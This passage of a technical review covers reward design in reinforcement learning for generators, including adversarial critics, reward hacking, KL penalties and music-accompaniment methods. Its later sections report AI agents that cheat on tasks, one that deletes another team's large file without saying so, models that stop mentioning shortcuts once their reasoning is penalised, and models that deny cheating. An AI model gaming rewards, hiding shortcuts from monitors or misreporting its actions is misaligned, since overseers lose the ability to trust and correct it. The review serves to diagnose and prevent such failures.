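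Scoring each solution once, at the end, usually worked best. On the same mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% with one score per solution, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% with a score for every token. Training by imitation reached 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the poor per-token result to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward.

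Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the best of the three versions beat imitation seven times. But the comparison with the expert's final answer gives the discriminator much of the information that an answer checker would use. Rewarding correct answers directly did better than the learned reward in all nine cases, so it is normally the better choice for a developer who can check answers. The learned reward can also help choose among several solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings.

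*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a related method for tasks without an answer checker. Its critic compares an expert's answer with the student's, and reinforcement learning trains both the critic and the student to reason before they respond.

### Critics that name an error

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the adversary a more specific task than recognising machine output. A critic names one likely error in the generator's answer, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An outside validator then checks the claim. If the error is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

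Using a critic to choose which claims to check can save many checks, because a single error is enough to show that an answer is not fully correct. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, two of them false. Checking one claim at random finds an error 10% of the time, while checking one chosen by a critic might find an error 50% of the time.

Wu and colleagues updated both models with DPO, though the same rewards could be used with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RLAC wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct, and its training needed 77,000 fact checks. Training that checked every fact needed 439,000 and reached 86.7%. The gain was smaller on programming tasks, where the RLAC model averaged 56.6 and a model rewarded by a fixed set of tests averaged 55.9, but RLAC used only about 9% as many training problems.

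Freezing the critic again let the generator exploit it. On programming tasks, the share of the critic's proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% when the critic was frozen, but stayed above 39% when it was trained alongside the generator. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote biographies, training with a frozen critic led to slightly higher accuracy (82.5% versus 81.7%) but fewer correct facts per biography (an average of 17.8 versus 21.6), because the generator had learned to avoid errors by writing less.

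The validator was also essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

### When asking whether output looks real fails

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training language models to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, for example what a terminal would print after a command. In one experiment, the reward came from a judge model that decided whether a prediction could plausibly have come from the real environment. Training with this reward "barely converges", according to the report.

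The judge rejected too many good predictions. When a prediction was identical or nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for deciding which was real. Group advantages can give these arbitrary decisions as much weight as sound ones.

The team also tried showing the judge the real output and asking whether the current model or its initial version had predicted it more closely. Training was slow because the reward was only 0 or 1 and the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible. Training converged steadily when the judge instead scored format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality separately, and programs checked some of the predictions exactly.

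This result does not directly contradict GAD's, because both the judges and the tasks differ. The Qwen team prompted its judge and did not retrain it on the model's latest output, whereas GAD retrains its discriminator throughout. A terminal command often has one correct output, which a good model can reproduce exactly, while GAD's discriminator could still recognise most of the student's chatbot answers. A realism reward provides less guidance as the output becomes more realistic, so a developer whose model is already close needs a reward for specific qualities or a direct check of correctness.

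## Recognising reward hacking and tracing its cause

A reward function that scores almost every output correctly can still ruin a generator. The policy gradient raises the probability of outputs that score above average, so over time the generator concentrates on the rare outputs whose rewards are too high.

Suppose a generator writes ordinary text 79% of the time, good text 20% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time. The reward function correctly scores ordinary text at 0.5 and good text at 0.8, but wrongly scores gibberish at 1. The push on each kind of text is its probability times its advantage.

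| Stage of training | Average reward | Push on good text | Push on gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 20% good, 79% ordinary, 1% gibberish | 0.565 | 0.047 | 0.004 |
| Later: 99% good, 1% gibberish | 0.802 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Good text gains the most probability at first because it is more common than gibberish, so quality rises. Once nearly all the text is good, the policy can raise its average reward only by writing more gibberish, which the reward has wrongly scored higher from the start. Quality then falls, giving the over-optimisation curve its rise and fall.

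### How rating models come to overrate bad output

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes of such errors in rating models. Raters may mislabel a group of examples. A feature unrelated to quality may happen to accompany high ratings (a spurious correlation). Or the generator may shift to outputs unlike any in the rating data, which the rating model has not learned how to score.

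They tested each cause on Sudoku, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The generator read the first 36 to 80 of the 81 numbers and wrote the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the whole grid was valid.

In the label-noise test, the classifier was trained on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of that half, 500 were actually invalid. These all ended in 7, and no other grid did. It classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it accepted all of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. Grids ending in 7 made up only one in 2,000 of the data, so the flaw could lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

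A generator trained by maximum likelihood completed 74.7% of grids correctly. During reward training, the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the outputs were valid and about 85% ended in 7. A KL penalty was active throughout, but Pang and colleagues had chosen its strength to maximise validation reward, which the same flawed classifier assigned.

In the test of spurious correlation, all the labels were correct. Almost every invalid grid repeated a number among its last nine, so the classifier could reach 99.9% accuracy by relying on that feature. The generator learned to avoid such repeats. In the first 1,500 training steps, 92.8% of its outputs without a repeat were still invalid, and these invalid grids received an average reward of 0.98.

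The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English. Pang and colleagues trained a model on experts' marks to predict which words of a translation were free of errors, and used its predictions as the reward. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors. After reward training, more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis, and BLEU had fallen from 23.1 to at best 21.0. In another run, the system inserted "conduct" where it made no sense, as in "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third, it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one phrase would only make the generator overuse another, perhaps one harder to notice.

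To test the effect of unfamiliar outputs, they trained a classifier only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other numbers. Reward training again raised the average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the grids were valid.

A learned reward can misjudge simple kinds of bad output that were missing or rare in its training data. One rating model judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of news articles, and the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. A summariser trained on this reward produced summaries of at most two tokens over 90% of the time. Pang and colleagues also found this problem when they trained a German-to-English system with BLEURT as the reward. The average BLEURT score on test data rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of very long passages became increasingly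 repetitive. Translations in which over 40% of three-token runs were repeats scored 42.7 on average, against 42.3 for those with under 20%. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were above that 40% level.

These categories also fit cases from earlier sections. The music generator that added voice-like sounds exploited a spurious correlation, while the student that wrote very long answers for a frozen discriminator was probably producing text unlike the discriminator's training data. Pang and colleagues show that a highly accurate reward can still be hacked, but not how often this happens, because they used small models and built the Sudoku flaws deliberately.

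### Captions that break off and an agent that made no slides

A hand-written reward uses no labels, so its errors come from what its author left out, as when the molecule generator produced very long chains of carbon.

When Rennie and colleagues trained image captioners on CIDEr, they at first left the end-of-caption marker out of the score. Captions then broke off after fragments such as "with a", which accounted for much of the gain. Many human captions contain "with a", so adding it is likely to produce a match, but the noun that should follow may not match. CIDEr-D's safeguards against repetition and unusual length did not stop this, because a caption can end in "with a" without being repetitive or too long.

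Counting the end marker as a word solved the problem. A broken caption then ends with the pair "a" plus end marker, which almost no human caption contains. CIDEr gives rare pairs the most weight, and the usual program treats an unseen pair as if it had occurred in one image's captions, so with 1,000 images its weight is ln 1,000 = 6.9. Suppose the caption's other six pairs each weigh 3 and all match the reference. The unmatched pair increases the length of the caption's vector from √54 = 7.3 to √(54 + 47.7) = 10.1, which lowers the cosine similarity for pairs by at least 27%.

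A more elaborate reward failed in *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026), which used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make business presentations. The model had 14 tools, including ones for searching the web, writing a slide and reviewing the deck, and up to 35 turns per episode. The reward for each turn was the change in the deck's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded.

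After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of its test presentations, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1. After 1,000 steps, it showed both reward hacking and mode collapse, calling the review tool on all 35 turns and making no slides. The tool reports the deck's status and always succeeds, even when the deck is empty, so the agent collected a reward of 0.01 per turn, or 0.35 in total.

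The quality part of the reward could not have caused the loop. Over an episode, the changes in quality add up to the final quality minus the starting quality, so a call that changes nothing earns no quality reward. The bonus, however, rewards each successful call, whatever the call achieves. Trying to make a slide was also risky because GRPO training deducted a full point for a call that failed to run and two for an unreadable one.

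Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the absence of a KL penalty and the use of only two samples per group. If the starting model would have called the review tool on 10% of turns, a KL coefficient of 0.04 would give a model that always called it a penalty of 0.04 × ln 10 = 0.09 per turn, nine times the bonus. With two samples, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of 1 and the other −1 however much their rewards differ, so making a good slide earns no more advantage than avoiding an error.

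The penalties may have mattered more than the bonus. The highest values in the training log were exactly zero, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to successful review calls. These values would have been 0.01 if they had included the bonus. Even without the bonus, a successful call worth zero is much better than a failed one worth −1. The researchers did not repeat the training with any of the suspected causes removed, so the contribution of each one is unknown.

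### Which reward errors matter

Not all errors in a reward cause damage. Shang and colleagues (April 2026) classify them by how they change which outputs the policy gradient makes more likely.

| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the generator can settle on the bad output |
| A common bad output scores above the current average but below the best output | Harmful: training can stall near it |
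| A bad output scores too high, but still below the average at the start | Usually harmless: it loses probability anyway |
| The starting generator almost never writes the wrongly scored output | Harmless for a limited time |
| A common, mediocre output scores too low | Helpful: training moves on to better outputs sooner |

Suppose the average reward is 0.4 and an essay that deserves 0.1 receives 0.3. Its advantage is −0.1 instead of −0.3, so it still becomes less likely. With exact gradients the average reward never falls, so the essay stays below average for the rest of training. If the essay received 0.6, its advantage would be positive, and the error would make it more likely instead of less.

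The slide agent's failure resembles the kind where training stalls. A finished deck of the quality reached at step 200 would have earned about 1.0, including the bonuses for roughly 20 calls and 0.1 for finishing, while repeating the review call earned 0.35. The loop was therefore far from the best available behaviour, but it was safe and easy to reach.

Errors on rare outputs are harmless only if the outputs are rare enough and, as noted earlier, the run is not too long. In the Sudoku experiment, only 0.1% of the examples labelled valid ended in 7, but even that was not rare enough, and the ending took over.

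Shang and colleagues also tested whether an error in the reward can help. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts that each contained two instructions. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Giving credit only for obeying both underrates partly correct answers, but it could lead the model to learn both instructions. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. In some runs, however, half credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so the model's initial probabilities of obeying each instruction do not alone determine which reward works better.

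The theory also helps explain why a rating model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well training with it will work. Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues tried a version that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answers score below the generator's current average. They trained four language models with 13 rating models each, and this version usually predicted the improvement better than plain accuracy. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A short trial run, judged by an independent measure, is a safer way to choose between rating models.

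### Cheating in current agents

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8%. The uncertainty is large. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

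These rates measure behaviour and do not identify what in training caused it. They also depend heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Without any further training, the rate rose to 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that had passed the check.

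A developer can test whether reward training causes cheating by running the same scenarios on checkpoints from before, during and after that training and counting how often each one cheats. The count must be reliable, but human inspection and language-model judges can both miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting exploits in terminal and coding tasks whose use a program can detect.

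### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of cheating. This check becomes less reliable if training also penalises what the reasoning contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

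The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. It is described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

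If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

A comparison run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning supports this explanation, because the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

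Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace examining its work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

Four checks, starting with the cheapest, would have exposed most of the failures described here:

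1. Read a random sample of outputs from several checkpoints, including the starting model. If a fault affects 10% of outputs, 50 random ones have a 99.5% chance of including it at least once.
2. Track length, repetition and the frequency of individual phrases or tool calls, and compare them with the starting model. In the Sudoku test, a final 7 went from about 0.1% of outputs to 85%. Separate figures for long and short inputs are useful, because an average over all inputs could have hidden the repetition in long translations.
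3. Compare the reward with a measure that training does not use. Between steps 200 and 300, the slide agent's average training reward rose from about −0.6 to −0.3 while the quality of its presentations fell from 0.724 to zero.
4. Inspect the outputs with the highest rewards, as well as those on which the reward and the outside measure disagree most. These are the likeliest places to find an exploit before it becomes common.

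The spread of the rewards is a poor substitute for these checks. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the wide spread at step 300 as a sign that their agent still behaved in varied ways. But when they ran the agent, it took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns.

Once a feature looks suspicious, the developer can add it to poor outputs and score them again. If adding an ellipsis to a bad translation raises its score, for example, the reward is flawed. The developer can then look for the same feature in the rating data behind a learned reward, or in the formula of a hand-written one, to work out how to fix it.

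| What the developer finds | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Raters gave examples with the feature the wrong labels | Label noise | Correct the labels and retrain the rating model |
| The labels are right, but nearly all examples with the feature are good | Spurious correlation | Add poor examples that have the feature and good ones that lack it |
| The data contains few examples with the feature or none | Outputs unlike the rating data | Have people rate recent outputs and retrain, or keep the generator closer to its starting point |
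| The formula gives points for the feature | Omission in a hand-written reward | Score the missing quality, or stop rewarding actions that achieve nothing |
| The reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts, but the solutions contain as many | Penalty on the reasoning | Remove the reasoning from what the reward can see |

Pang and colleagues consider repeated rounds of human rating effective because raters see the generator's latest exploits and mark them down. This can be too expensive, especially in translation, where the raters may have to be bilingual. A discriminator trained alongside the generator is cheaper, and Pang and colleagues suggest it could at least catch outputs that are obviously unlike real text.

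For the slide agent, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam propose penalising status calls or reducing their reward with each repetition. They also suggest a KL penalty and groups of four to eight samples. Testing these changes one at a time would show which suspected cause was responsible.

Training should then restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became dominant. An agent that calls the same tool on every turn produces groups of identical samples, so even a corrected reward gives every sample in a group the same score and provides no useful policy gradient.

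## Keeping the generator close to its training data

A sequence that exploits the reward does little harm if the generator almost never produces it. Developers therefore often add a second term to the objective that keeps the generator close to the sequences it first learned to imitate. This term is usually a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen reference model, but it can also come from a discriminator that compares the output with the real sequences.

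### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

J = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

An exact formula gives the best possible generator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

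R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every sequence, the solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) over all sequences. The best generator takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives a shorter derivation of the same optimum. The objective J equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), and the first term does not depend on the generator. Training with the penalty therefore minimises the KL divergence from the generator to π*.

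The coefficient β determines how much a difference in reward matters. For the two outputs in the table, which are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1, the optimal odds are e^(0.1/β) to 1 in favor of the one with the higher reward.

| Coefficient β | Odds in favour of the better output | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
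| 0.04 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

A gap of 0.1 between two scores from a rating model may be noise. A coefficient of at least 0.1/ln 3 ≈ 0.09 keeps such a gap from producing odds above 3 to 1.

Values of β from different projects are hard to compare, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GRPO makes comparison harder still, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by it. If that standard deviation is 0.05, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.002. As the outputs become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens further. This may help explain why a β of 0.04 did not preserve variety in the long SMART runs.

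The formula also shows how well the penalty protects against a rare exploit. Suppose the reference model produces the exploit once in a million outputs, and its reward is one point higher than that of every other output. At β = 0.1, the exploit's weight relative to all other outputs is 10⁻⁶ × e¹⁰ = 0.022, so it makes up about 2% of the optimal generator's output. Halving β to 0.05 raises the weight to 485 and the share to 99.8%.

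Jaques and colleagues brought the exponential form from control theory to sequence generators with Sequence Tutor. The methods they adapted penalised distance from the previous version of the policy, or from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Neither penalty would preserve what a network had learned from real songs, so they penalised distance from a frozen copy of the pre-trained network instead. Their constant c has the same role as β. At c = 0.5, the 100-point penalty for an excessively repeated note divides that note's odds under the optimal policy by e²⁰⁰, which is far more than enough to cancel the reference model's strong preference for repeats.

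### When the penalty helps and when it only slows learning

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the penalty in a setting small enough to analyse. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node graph. The model first imitated random walks, then received a reward of 1 for each valid path.

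Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and kept losing variety afterwards. Eventually it wrote the same path in all 100 attempts at a pair, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued. With a penalty, the model kept many different paths but solved fewer of the training pairs. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered accuracy further.

Their theory explains why the starting model matters. Suppose one next node leads to the target and the only alternative does not. At a coefficient of 0.5, the penalised optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of choosing the good node by e² = 7.4. A starting probability of 0.5 rises to 0.88, but one of 0.01 rises only to 0.07, because the penalty prevents most of the learning. Lowering the coefficient to 0.1 would raise that 0.07 to 0.996. The penalty therefore suits a starting model that already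 finds good answers fairly often.

In larger models, even a good starting point may not prevent deterioration. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and saved the checkpoint with the highest score on separate competition problems. It then continued training from that checkpoint, which also served as the reference model. Without a KL penalty, the score fell. Penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. When the original base model was the reference instead, the trained model deteriorated quickly.

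The reward here was an answer check, which stayed accurate throughout, but the generator had settled on ways of solving the training problems that did not carry over to new ones. Huang and colleagues trace the failure to the direction of the divergence. Raising the coefficient greatly reduced KL(π‖π_ref), which the penalty measures, but had much less effect on KL(π_ref‖π), which rises when the generator drops something the reference model does. If the reference model uses ten equally common methods and the generator keeps only one, the penalised divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0023, while the reward for a correct answer is 1.

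The remedy was to place one correct answer from the reference model in every group of samples, so that training would keep rewarding methods the generator might otherwise lose. This prevented the decline, and adjusting the update to account for the mixture of samples raised the final score further.

Developers who omit the penalty when training reasoning models argue that it holds the model back, but the evidence for this is weaker than the practice suggests. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 against DAPO, which has no penalty, on three small models. DAPO's average accuracy on mathematics tests was higher by 1.5, 1.6 and 5.2 percentage points. But the DAPO runs also had a higher clipping limit, which can improve results by itself, and a coefficient of 0.001 restrains a model very little. The averages also come from each run's best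 checkpoint, so they don't reflect the later collapse of runs without a penalty, which happened after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Training on a mixture of prompt formats, also without a penalty, postponed the collapse past 2,000 steps but did not rule it out.

The penalty is most useful when the reward is unreliable and the starting model is already good, or when samples come from an outdated policy, as in the asynchronous runs of Shah and colleagues. It mostly slows learning when the starting model rarely succeeds and the reward can be trusted. In either case, it does little to prevent mode collapse. Sinha and colleagues point out that maximising the average reward creates pressure towards collapse, which the penalty only counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small coefficient can even steer an imperfect network towards a single correct output.

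### Using a discriminator as the anchor

A reference model only approximates the data, and a KL penalty toward it preserves its faults too. A discriminator compares the generator with the data directly. If the discriminator is ideal, its average logit on generated sequences equals −KL(π‖p), where p is the distribution of real sequences. Adding β times the logit to the task reward therefore gives the same objective as before, with the data distribution in place of the reference model, and the best generator becomes p(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

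In practice the discriminator is not ideal, and developers usually choose other forms of the reward. But the formula shows that developers who use a discriminator still have to trade reward against closeness to the training data. Giving the discriminator a small weight leads to the same extreme odds as a small KL coefficient.

### ORGAN

Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, added a hand-written reward to SeqGAN. The combined reward for a sequence is

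λD + (1 − λ)O

where D is the discriminator's score, O is the hand-written reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the mixing weight. At λ = 1 the method is SeqGAN, and at λ = 0 it is ordinary reinforcement learning on the hand-written reward. Most experiments used 0.5.

ORGAN also discourages repetition directly, by dividing the reward of a repeated sequence by the number of copies. If a melody that would earn 0.8 appears four times, each copy receives 0.2, less than a mediocre melody that appears once and earns 0.3.

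The researchers trained on 1,000 folk melodies, each a little over two bars long, and on 5,000 small molecules in SMILES notation. One melody reward, tonality, counted perfect fifths, such as C to G. The other measured the share of intervals that were steps between neighbouring notes of a scale. They also tested a Wasserstein version, in which the discriminator estimates how far probability would have to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. This is meant to keep its scores informative even when it can easily tell generated samples from real ones. Each cell of the table gives the reward score, then diversity.

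| Reward | Likelihood training | Reward alone | ORGAN | Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melodies: tonality | 0.007 / 0.221 | 0.478 / 0.100 | 0.372 / 0.268 | 0.177 / 0.268 |
| Melodies: steps | 0.010 / 0.221 | 0.829 / 0.321 | 0.632 / 0.433 | 0.622 / 0.134 |
| Molecules: druglikeness | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.95 |
| Molecules: ease of synthesis | 0.23 / 0.64 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
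| Molecules: solubility | 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.90 |

The tonality results favor ORGAN most. Training on the reward alone more than halved the diversity of the melodies, while ORGAN kept over three-quarters of the tonality score that reward-only training reached and produced more varied melodies than likelihood training did. But on druglikeness, reward-only training gave a higher score and more diversity than ORGAN, whose diversity fell below that of likelihood training. The Wasserstein version of ORGAN was the most diverse on all three molecule rewards but the least diverse on the steps reward. The standard version never scored higher than reward-only training on the reward being optimized.

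The diversity scores for melodies and molecules are not comparable. For melodies, diversity was the average number of edits needed to turn one generated melody into another. For molecules, the program compared each generated molecule with a sample of the training data, not with the rest of the output, so a generator that kept writing one unusual molecule could score well. Guimaraes and colleagues noticed that training on solubility alone favoured very simple strings such as "N" and "CCCCCC", yet the resulting generator's diversity of 0.75 was practically the same as ORGAN's. *ChemGAN challenge for drug discovery* (2017) instead measured variety within the output, and found that neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor ORGAN matched the variety of natural molecules with the same property.

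The discriminator kept some properties of the output close to the training data. Training molecules averaged 15.4 characters, and the adversarial generators stayed at about that length. Generators trained on reward alone averaged 9.4 characters when rewarded for ease of synthesis and 21.3 when rewarded for druglikeness. Staying close to the data can also be a limitation. The best generator's most druglike molecules were no more druglike than the top ones in the training data, but a chemist may be looking for molecules that exceed those.

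The best mixing weight depended on the model, the data and the reward, so a developer would have to search for it. The published results also do not separate the effect of the discriminator from the effect of dividing the reward among copies.

### ReaLchords: live accompaniment with a better-informed anchor

Live accompaniment is a hard test for both anchors. A person plays a melody, and the generator must choose each chord before the note it will accompany is played. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, first trained such a generator by maximum likelihood on 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords. It had severe exposure bias. Once its chords stopped fitting the melody, it continued its own progression regardless of what the person played.

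The generator was then trained on two coherence rewards, neither of which needed human ratings. One network converts the melody and the chords into separate embeddings, and the reward increases with their similarity. It learned from pairs from the same song and mismatched pairs from different songs. The other network reads melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they belong to the same song. Both networks stay frozen while the generator trains and only score its output. Further penalties discouraged silence, early endings and chords held for too long.

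The KL penalty limited drift and also pushed the live generator to anticipate upcoming melody notes, because it penalized departures from an "offline" model that had learned to write chords given the whole melody. The table gives the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord, and the entropy of the chord lengths, a measure of rhythmic variety.

| System | Melody note in chord | Entropy of chord lengths |
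|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 37.0% | 2.21 |
| KL penalty towards the offline model, no coherence reward | 46.4% | 1.80 |
| Coherence rewards, KL penalty towards the starting model | 46.1% | 1.56 |
| ReaLchords: coherence rewards, KL penalty towards the offline model | 48.2% | 1.35 |
| Offline model | 63.7% | 1.90 |
| Real songs | 70.9% | 2.19 |

The penalty for diverging from the offline model produced most of the gain in harmony, even without a coherence reward. A generator can therefore learn from a reference model, as well as be restrained by it, if the reference model is better than the starting model. Adding the coherence rewards improved harmony slightly further but made the rhythm much less varied. The generator tended to hold each chord for two or four beats, which Wu and colleagues describe as a preference for "safer" progressions.

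Ten musicians compared eight-second clips and preferred every tuned system to the likelihood-trained one, and ReaLchords to the system trained without coherence rewards. The clips were too short to show whether a system repeats the same few chords over a longer performance. When the researchers suddenly moved the melody to a distant key, ReaLchords recovered within a few beats, but the likelihood-trained generator never did.

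### GAPT: adding a discriminator to ReaLchords

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) aimed to fix this sameness in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their method, GAPT, keeps the coherence rewards, rule-based penalties and offline reference model, and adds a discriminator that learns to tell generated chord sequences from real ones.

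The KL penalty had not prevented the collapse. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the objective also included a small bonus for entropy. A penalty this small barely restrains a generator. If a few safe progressions make up 1% of what the reference model would write, a generator that writes only these, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The penalty then lowers its reward by only 0.0046, which even a tiny gain in coherence would offset.

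GAPT's adversarial reward is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the chords are real. If the safe progressions also make up 1% of real music, an ideal discriminator gives them a score of 0.01/(0.01 + 1) = 0.0099 once the generator writes nothing else. Their reward is then 0.01, compared with 0.69 for a generator that matches the data. Collapse therefore lowers the reward by 0.68, about 150 times as much as under the KL penalty. This ratio depends on the KL coefficient, and GAPT's published tests do not include a larger one. A very weak KL penalty failed in those tests, but they do not show whether a stronger one would also fail.

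The discriminator's only input is the chords. In a test where it also received the melody, the output was less varied and the harmony worse than in standard GAPT. The researchers suspect that the discriminator had memorised particular melody-chord pairs from the training songs. Without the melody, it can only assess whether the chords resemble real music, so the coherence rewards measure how well they fit what the player is playing.

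### When GAPT's discriminator may update

Training lasts 1,000 PPO updates. For the first 200, the program updates the discriminator after every fifth policy update. After that, it updates the discriminator only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0.

An average of 1.0 corresponds to a score of about 0.63, so the generator has to fool the discriminator more often than not before the discriminator is updated. This keeps the discriminator from becoming too strong. It also limits the usual danger of a frozen reward, because an exploit that raises the score far enough triggers an update. In the reported run, the discriminator was updated 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times in the remaining 800 steps, so the reward stayed fixed for most of the generator's training.

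### GAPT's results

The researchers trained the chord generator on three collections of pop and folk songs. They tested it on held-out songs from those collections and on Wikifonia, a collection not used in training. Each cell of the table gives harmony (the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord), then the Vendi score of the chord sequences.

| System | Held-out songs | Wikifonia | Live sessions with musicians |
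|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.368 / 29.5 | 0.362 / 16.4 | 0.448 / 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 / 21.0 | 0.475 / 8.4 | 0.462 / 9.8 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 / 20.8 | 0.447 / 8.0 | Not tested |
| GAPT | 0.497 / 26.6 | 0.470 / 11.3 | 0.467 / 11.8 |
| Real chords | 0.727 / 27.9 | 0.784 / 11.0 | – |

On held-out songs, the discriminator closed about four-fifths of the gap in variety between the collapsed generator and real music, without any loss of harmony. Over three training runs, the Vendi score, which measures variety, averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of only 1.5 and 1.1. The gain was larger when a version of GRPO replaced PPO, with the score rising from 16.9 to 26.6. However, the Vendi score used embeddings from one of the coherence reward networks, so it was not fully independent of the training reward.

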